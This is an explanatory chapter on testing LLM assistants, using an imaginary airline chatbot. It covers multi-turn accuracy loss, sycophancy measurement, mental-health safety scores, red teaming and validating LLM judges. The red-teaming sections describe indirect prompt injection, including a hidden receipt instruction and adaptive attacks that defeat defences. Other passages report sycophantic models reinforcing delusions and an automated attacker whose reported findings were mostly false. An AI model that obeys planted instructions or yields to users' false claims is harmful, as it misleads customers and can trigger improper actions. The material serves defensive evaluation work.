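In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when users reveal a request gradually. They split each of 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The split version begins by asking only how long before Jay is ready. A simulated user then adds at most one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

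The researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, to check that splitting the task hadn't removed any information. They ran each version ten times on 15 models, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1's average scores, out of 100, were typical:

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
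| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, the bulleted version kept 95% of the original score on average. Spreading the pieces over several messages lowered the score by an average of 39%.

Most of this loss came from inconsistency. For each task, the researchers defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from run to run. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choice didn't solve the problem.

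Models tended to offer a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into two messages was enough to cause the problem. Repeating every requirement in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 93.0 on the original requests, but developers of a real product can't know in advance which message will be the last. When every user message repeated all the earlier details, GPT-4o scored only 65.3.

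### Results on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Models also do worse when users change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), simulated users revised details or switched to a different request, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with a single complete request. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 generally did worse as the changes accumulated.

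Splitting a task over several messages doesn't always hurt performance. In *FronTalk* (2026), which tests website programming, GPT-4o did better with several messages, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did better with everything in one message. Working in steps can make each step easier. The effect may depend on whether a message contains a complete piece of work, such as adding a menu, or only a fragment of a question.

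Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. Its remedy is a second model that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) instead trained the models. Before training, they lost at least 31%, and training recovered 75% to 100% of that loss, although the smallest model got worse at single-message tasks. The airline could use the same split requests to compare the two fixes on refunds.

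### How a simulated user can mislead the tester

A simulated user can make mistakes, such as leaving out a fact, and the tester may then blame the product for them. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand. They found errors by the simulator or the other automated parts in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still be unrealistic. This one always supplied enough information eventually and rarely went off topic, so the researchers expect real conversations to go worse. But it also revealed one fact at a time, which may be harder on the model than what most customers do. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that each conversation received the score of its best answer, even if a worse one followed, which favours the model.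 These choices bias the result in different directions, so the 39% loss can't be read as the share of real users who get a worse answer.

The airline should read a sample of transcripts before trusting the scores. It can discard trials in which the simulated customer invented a booking or forgot its goal. It can also compare the simulated customers with real ones, who make typos, change their minds and leave halfway through.

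### Measuring sycophancy

A sycophancy test keeps the question the same and changes the opinion attached to it. The airline could ask whether a basic ticket is refundable after three days with no opinion, with "I'm sure it is" and with "I assume it isn't". Suppose that, over 100 such questions, the assistant answers 94 correctly when the customer's opinion is right and 70 correctly when the customer's opinion is wrong. The 24-point difference measures how far the customer's opinion sways the answer. For questions without a right answer, the tester can present opposite views from two customers and count how often the assistant agrees with both.

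In a longer test, a simulated customer keeps repeating a false claim, and the tester records when the assistant accepts it. Some cases should include real new evidence, such as a receipt for a flexible ticket, because otherwise an assistant that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

The experiment by Naveed and Fain, described earlier, used both kinds of test. Changing only the system prompt greatly altered how often the model gave in to pressure, so the airline has to test the assistant with its own system prompt. Stored memory may also make sycophancy worse. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen this happen in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

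OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But the safety scores it published for its October and November 2025 updates don't cover sycophancy, so outsiders can't use them to check whether the improvement lasted.

### OpenAI's tests for distress and emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. More than 170 clinicians helped write ideal responses, analyse the model's answers and rate their safety. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, then used language models to grade answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

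| Subject | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 | Clinicians' count of undesired responses, October GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

The automated scores and the clinicians' reviews use different older models for comparison, so they can't be checked directly against each other. Still, the clinicians found about 40% to 50% fewer undesired responses than before, a smaller improvement than scores above 90% might suggest. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

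The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. Some of that agreement could be chance, since two clinicians who each approved 80% of responses at random would agree 68% of the time. A score of 92% therefore shows that the model usually followed OpenAI's guides, but clinicians may disagree about some of those responses.

OpenAI built a separate set of long-conversation cases that were especially likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. About two weeks later, it reported that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88% on mental health and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 94% and 99% for the October model. Early measurements on real users suggested a slight improvement in mental health, but with low statistical confidence.

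Comparing scores from different reports can be misleading. The August GPT-5 model's emotional reliance score was 51% in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and 69% in the GPT-5.1 addendum two weeks later. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change.

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced simulated users whose messages respond to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says these tests grade every assistant message and report the share that comply with policy. Even when this share is high, many conversations can contain a violation. If 98% of replies comply and failures occur independently, only 45% of 40-reply conversations will have no violations. Real failures probably cluster in some conversations, so OpenAI could make the result clearer by also reporting the share of conversations with no violation.

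In August 2026, these tests showed that GPT-5.6 Sol performed significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline in experiments with real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the experiments may have included too few people in danger to reveal the problem.

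Some risks become clear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI also reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains on conversations in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention.

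### The state lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. On 14 October, eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that Arizona alleges ChatGPT has sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents or friends. The states also say that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately.

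OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate it. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the teen version's protections don't work as intended.

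OpenAI's test scores can't settle these cases, because a high score on simulated conversations doesn't show that a particular teenager received a safe answer. Measuring how common unsafe answers are also takes more than one terrible conversation. In its *Update on mental health related work*, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement on earlier cases until the facts came out in court.

### What only studies of real users can show

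A test with simulated users can show whether an assistant encourages a lonely user to call a friend, but only a study of real people can show whether they make the call or whether months of use leave them lonelier.

Logs of real conversations help, but the most serious cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag 9,993. Small changes in the detector could therefore change the measured rate a lot.

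An A/B test with 100,000 users would include only about 70 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A/B tests also usually end too soon to detect a slow change in someone's friendships.

Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, so comparing heavy users with light users can't show whether the chatbot made them lonelier. To test this, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to different versions for several months and measure their sleep, well-being and contact with friends. They should also follow up with people who stop using the product, since those people no longer appear in its logs. But researchers can't ethically give people in crisis a version they expect to be worse. For the rarest and most serious harms, they have to rely on incident reports and on comparisons before and after a change to the product, which are weaker evidence of what caused the harm.

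## Red teaming

Red teaming is a search for failures that nobody has listed yet. People or programs act as adversaries or careless users and adapt to the product's responses. The tests described so far check for failures that somebody has already imagined, such as a refund paid without an identity check. A fixed test set runs the same cases on every version, so it can measure how often known failures occur and whether a new version has fewer of them.

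*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from the Singaporean government agency IMDA, treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary because even a well-designed benchmark leaves blind spots. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's red team, explains that new abilities can bring harms that no existing benchmark measures. For example, the team connected a language model to speech software and showed that scammers could use the combination to hold persuasive conversations. Once a red team has found such a harm, others can build a benchmark for it.

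### What a successful attack proves

If a tester talks the imaginary airline's assistant into refunding a basic ticket after three days, the airline learns that the assistant can make this mistake, but not how many customers will run into it. Red teamers choose messages that are likely to cause trouble and keep trying until something works, so their success rate is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The airline needs a sample of ordinary use to estimate how often customers will see the failure.

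*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof". It also argues that attack success rates often can't be compared, partly because studies count repeated tries differently. If a harmful request works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. In one published comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, counting the best of 392 answers to each request, and 31% for a rival method, counting only one answer to each.

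Chouldechova and colleagues then sent an older model, Llama 2, 160 undisguised requests 50 times each, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attack methods on the same model, though it used a different grader.

### How an exercise runs

An exercise starts with a scope and a threat model, which describes who might cause a failure, how, and with what result. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards. For the airline, the harm might be money paid to someone who isn't owed it. A fraudster with a stolen booking number could cause it, and so could an employee who can edit the policy documents. Zhou points out that curious users and harmless requests that resemble attacks can also trigger failures. Microsoft's team therefore plays ordinary users as well as attackers. It considers harmful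 content probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone gets it through a deliberate attack.

The airline then has to choose participants. IMDA suggests subject experts, AI experts and the people who will use the product, in proportions that depend on the aim. Software can add many more attempts.

| Participants | What they might find at the airline | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
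| Security staff | A route to another customer's booking | They may not know the fare rules |
| Fares specialists | A false but plausible reading of the policy that the assistant accepts | They may not know common attack methods |
| Customers | Failures caused by confusion, dialect or another language | They may explore unsystematically |
| Programs | A failure that only one wording in hundreds triggers | They search where their instructions point |

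Language matters for an airline. In late 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence had experts in culture and linguistics from nine Asian countries test models in their own languages. The experts found that cultural bias was not uncommon even in everyday use without any attack.

Written rules define what participants may test and what counts as a failure. Vague criteria can invalidate the results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from a published test. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The airline could avoid this problem by counting an attack as successful only if the booking system records a payment that the airline's policy forbids. Participants should work in an isolated copy of the product, and IMDA advises limiting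 their exposure to distressing material.

During the exercise, the team should save every transcript, including those of failed attempts, along with the product's version and settings. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recommends that logs distinguish a model's refusal from a server error. Its researchers confused the two in their first draft and had to reclassify their results.

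The team next rates each finding by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Under IMDA's guide, the rating depends on who would suffer, which other systems the product can reach, and whether a person reviews its output. A $300 payment that any customer could obtain by rewording a request is more urgent than a rude joke that takes forty carefully planned messages to produce. IMDA recommends a simple scale because raters struggle to apply a detailed one consistently.

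At Microsoft, the red team reports problems and the product teams fix them. The red team may then attack again, because a fix can be too narrow or introduce a new risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle, and Microsoft repeated it several times while preparing its Phi-3 models.

Finally, each finding becomes a permanent test. The airline should keep the original attack and add several rewordings, because a repair may block only the exact words. It should also add a legitimate request that resembles the attack, in case the repair blocks too much. Each test needs several trials, because an attack can fail once even if the repair didn't work. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition into a reusable test set. When they reran the attacks on the same models,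 some no longer worked.

### Instructions hidden in what the product reads

Suppose a customer uploads a hotel receipt to support a claim. The receipt has a line at the bottom, in white letters on a white background, asking any assistant that reads it to end its reply with a poem about penguins. The customer may not know the line is there. If the assistant's reply ends with the poem, the assistant has followed an instruction in a document it was only supposed to read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

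The penguin poem is a harmless test for a serious weakness, because someone who can make the assistant write a poem may also be able to make it issue a refund. The weakness exists because the product combines the airline's instructions, the customer's message and the receipt into one prompt, and models often fail to distinguish the text they should obey from the text they should only read.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant such instructions. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

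Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look worse by scenario, since Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. A company that reports only the share of successful attempts can make a product with many weak points look almost secure.

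These rates don't show how often attacks succeed in the real world. Participants could read the conversation before planting their text, and they knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But the averages include failed attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker might do better. Newer models have also replaced those in the study. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the organisers repeated the competition through August 2026 and run a bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws in production agents.

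Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output. The airline therefore needs to limit what its assistant can do if it follows a planted instruction. If the refund tool itself enforces the identity check, the instruction can't bypass it. Testers should examine separately whether the model follows the instruction and whether the tool blocks the payment.

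### Why red teams attack the whole product

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. It found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that many effective attacks combined weaknesses in several components. In one video-processing product, testing the language model alone would have missed an outdated piece of conventional software that could have given an attacker access to internal systems.

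The way a message enters the product matters too. One model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but was much easier to fool with images. If the airline's assistant accepts photographs of receipts, a red team that only types messages will not test that route.

The product also determines how much harm a failure does. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model poses much greater risks when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. They draw on one company's experience and don't report how many failures each method found. Their examples show that attacks on whole products can find faults outside the model, but not how common those faults are.

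### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text against every defence, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack when it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

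One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Another marks which parts of the prompt to trust. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while an adaptive search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one benchmark, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even without an added defence, but the adaptive program succeeded in 75% of cases.

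Some filters, which try to detect attacks before they reach the model, were harder to beat. The program got past one, PIGuard, 71% of the time when the filter protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. But PIGuard also cut the share of legitimate tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

These attackers had ample computing power, and some received detailed feedback from the defence. A casual fraudster may have neither, so a filter that fails against these attackers can still be useful. But the results limit what the airline can conclude from its permanent tests, because a saved attack is fixed. Passing those tests shows that known weaknesses remain repaired. To find out how the assistant copes with an attacker who adapts, testers have to search for new attacks.

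### People and programs as attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the program succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of the program, which might have done better if restarted several times. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

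*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges at Crucible, a website where people practise attacking protected language models. Users solved the challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their attack, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

The users chose their own methods, so the difference may partly reflect skill or persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The researchers first classified every session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so people who gave up quickly would have lowered the manual success rate. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated attacks, but users may have automated only the challenges they couldn't solve quickly.

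Neither study shows that people or programs are better in general, because neither gave them equal time, money or attempts. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people look for promising ideas and programs try many variations. Microsoft's team works in a similar way with PyRIT, a tool it built to generate and score attacks. The team still relies on experts to judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

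IMDA's guide describes how the testing company Prism Eval tested AskMax, the customer-service chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, with an automated attacker that sent messages, scored the replies and refined its next attempts. The tests covered six categories, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. An airline whose assistant can also issue refunds would need to add categories for harmful actions.

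### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed research and recent industry exercises and found no clear agreement on what red teaming means or what role it should play in regulation. They accept that it can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", a display of safety that does little to reduce danger. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that companies can use red teaming to show the public that they are already addressing its concerns. Even *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes a model for public red teaming, says the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

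An organisation can also restrict which harms its red team looks for before testing starts. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, one participant's team worked from a predetermined list of keywords, which limited the harms it assessed. Such a team could truthfully report few problems while missing harms outside its list.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the instructions given to red teamers matter in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, the risks they named and whether they defined harm. They then used a program to adapt instructions from five real exercises and carry out 22,500 attacks.

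The type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as which model was attacked. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Each of the five original sets of instructions either had or lacked each feature, so other differences between the sets may explain part of these gaps. Human red teamers may also respond differently from the program.

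Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate means little unless readers know what instructions the attackers received. They recommend describing the instructions in general terms where publishing the exact wording could help real attackers. If a company states the scope, the effort and the rule for stopping, outsiders can see what a result covers, which partly answers the charge of security theatre.

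The airline might report that two security engineers and two fares specialists spent 60 hours trying to obtain improper refunds in English and Spanish. They had access to the system prompt and stopped after ten consecutive hours without a new kind of failure. They didn't test uploaded documents, so the results would provide some evidence about typed refund requests but none about instructions hidden in receipts. The stopping rule matters because a team that stopped at its first success would report one failure, however many existed. Reporting these details doesn't improve a poor search, and readers also need to know how independent the testers were.

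### When a search finds nothing

If red teaming finds no failures, the product may be sound or the search may have been too weak. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of exposing a failure, the chance that all *n* attempts miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that appears in 1% of attempts, the chance of missing it is 82% after 20 attempts and 5% after 300. Real attempts are rarely independent, and 300 rewordings of one idea may reveal nothing about a different kind of attack.

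Automated attackers don't always exploit a vulnerability, even when one is known to exist. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reports 400 runs in which language models attacked a system known to be vulnerable. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, so a single run with GPT-4o-mini would have fallen short 44% of the time. However, GPT-4o-mini tried a greater variety of attack routes, which could make it more useful over many runs.

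Time spent isn't a sufficient measure of effort either. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a simple automated agent found nothing in 180 seconds, while an enhanced one reported 26 problems in the same time. Only five of the 26 were real attacks, so someone also has to check an agent's reports.

Red teams may keep finding successful attacks for a long time as they make more attempts. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that an automated attacker kept finding more successful attacks, and more combinations of risk and strategy, as it generated more attempts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against each model also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

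The airline can check how well the red team searches by planting a few weaknesses in the test copy without telling the team. For example, it could let one type of uploaded document bypass the approval rule for refunds above $500. If the team misses most of the planted weaknesses, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. If it finds them all, the airline has better evidence that the team would have found other weaknesses of the same kind, but still knows little about attacks that neither the team nor the people who planted the weaknesses thought of.

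## How test verdicts are made and checked

Code, LLM judges and people tend to make different mistakes when grading. Teams therefore have to test their graders as well as their products, and check that their reference answers are correct.

### What code, LLM judges and people can decide

Anthropic recommends using code where possible, an LLM judge where the criterion needs more flexibility, and people sparingly, to check the other two.

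| Grader | What it can decide | Typical errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Facts in the records, such as the amount paid or the order of two steps | Rejects good answers in an unexpected form; ignores anything without a written check | Almost nothing per trial, plus the time to write the checks |
| LLM judge | Questions of meaning, such as whether a customer agreed to an amount | Too lenient or too strict; sensitive to its instructions and to the order of answers | Often a few cents or less per verdict |
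| Person | Anything a specialist can work out from the record, including faults in the criteria | Oversights, tiredness and disagreement with other specialists | Minutes or hours of a specialist's time |

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports that a small model judged 2,160 customer-service conversations twice each for $5.10, or about a quarter of a cent per conversation. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about three cents per verdict.

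Suppose a customer tells the imaginary airline's assistant that her father has died and that she wants to cancel her $300 flexible ticket. The assistant verifies her identity and offers a $300 refund. She replies, "ok, whatever, just do it". The assistant makes the payment and writes, "Great news! Your refund is on its way."

| Grader | What it checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The identity check succeeded before the payment, and the database shows one refund of $300 | Pass |
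| LLM judge | The customer agreed to the amount, and the last message is clear and polite | Pass |
| Complaints specialist | The conversation is one the airline would be content to have had | Fail, because of "Great news!" |

Code would recognise "ok, whatever" as agreement only if somebody had listed the phrase. The judge applied its rubric, a set of written criteria that covered politeness but not bereavement. The specialist caught the problem, but couldn't have told from the conversation alone whether the $300 had left the airline's account. The airline can now add bereavement to the rubric so that the judge checks for it.

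A gap in the rubric can also hide problems that the judge has already described. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In its written notes on 220 test conversations, it described 114 suspected faults in the cart or the order confirmation, and it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". None led to a failed test, because the software that gave the final verdict didn't use the judge's scores. The software failed a test only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule. In one batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A team should therefore plant a known fault and check that it changes the final verdict.

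### How to validate an LLM judge

To validate a judge, specialists first label a sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs conversations the judge passed as well as ones it failed, so that the specialists can find failures it missed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the researchers told labellers to flag an ambiguous criterion instead of guessing, and they rechecked the evidence behind every disagreement.

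The next step is to measure agreement beyond chance. Suppose a specialist and the judge each pass 90 of 100 conversations, and give the same verdict on 88. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

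Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that, for all of them, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict dominates. Gwet's AC₁, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.85 for the same 100 conversations. It also helps to report sensitivity, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of sound conversations that it passes. Here the judge flagged only 4 of the specialist's 10 failures, a sensitivity of 40%, and passed 84 of the 90 sound conversations, a specificity of 93%. The judge missed most failures despite agreeing with the specialist on 88% of conversations.

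*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of these two figures, because ordinary accuracy depends on how common failures are. A judge that passed everything would be 90% accurate in this sample, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Some biases need their own tests. A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, so testers should run each comparison in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* found that judges often had severe position bias even when they gave the same verdicts on repeated runs. It also found that the bias towards long answers reported in 2023 had become very small in all 21 models it tested.

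A judge may also choose a winner when the rubric doesn't determine one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges the exact scores of two answers on five criteria and told them to declare no winner if each answer was better on at least one. Six open-weight models with reasoning switched off made no errors on the clear cases, but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't determine which criterion matters more if the rubric doesn't rank them. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to read the answers itself and use a rubric without a ranking, it chose a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. If the airline wants answers to be both brief and complete, its rubric has to specify which matters more.

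The airline should rerun the labelled sample whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions. It should also recheck the judge when it changes the assistant's model, because a judge can be better at grading one model's answers than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that, on biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a balanced accuracy of about 69% on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 55% on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

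### When failures are rare

Like the detector for signs of psychosis or mania described earlier, even a good judge raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of the airline's conversations contain a real failure, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 10,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound conversations | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
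| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.7% of conversations, more than three times the true failure rate, and only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are right.

The airline can recover the true rate if it knows how often the judge errs. If θ is the true failure rate, the share of conversations that the judge flags is

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

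θ = (*p* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 2%.

The correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual verdicts. Someone still has to read the 670 conversations the judge marked as failures to find the 180 real ones, and the other 20 real failures are among the conversations it passed.

It also needs good estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose specialists labelled 100 sound conversations and the judge wrongly flagged five, which gives the 95% specificity. By chance, it could easily have flagged three or seven. With three, the corrected failure rate would be 4.3%, and with seven it would be slightly below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled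 sound conversations, the airline's margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Labelling 2,000 sound conversations would reduce it to about 1.3 points. When failures are rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into measuring false alarms.

The correction becomes unreliable as the judge's sensitivity and specificity approach what guessing would give, because the denominator approaches zero and magnifies every error in the estimates. It can also give misleading results when a team measures the judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, this made the more accurate model look less accurate, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct result. Zhang and colleagues also point out that there is nothing to correct if the grader never reports a failure.

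### Why graders struggled with policy compliance

Im (November 2026) compared four automatic graders on 2,160 simulated conversations from the airline and retail tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. The first compared the final records with the benchmark's reference answer. The second was an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, that read the transcript, and the third was the same judge with the policy added to its instructions. The fourth was a rule in code that checked only whether the agent changed a record when the task required it and left the records alone otherwise.

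Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations, then settled their disagreements in a meeting. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing records. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. It includes a stronger judge that Im ran only on the labelled sample.

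| Grader | Request handled correctly | Policy compliance | Decision to change records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference answer | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| Simple rule | 0.766 | 0.595 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.599 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0.580 | 0.460 | 0.557 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.556 |

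On policy compliance, the four main graders scored between 0.595 and 0.672. Answering "compliant" every time would have scored 0.688.

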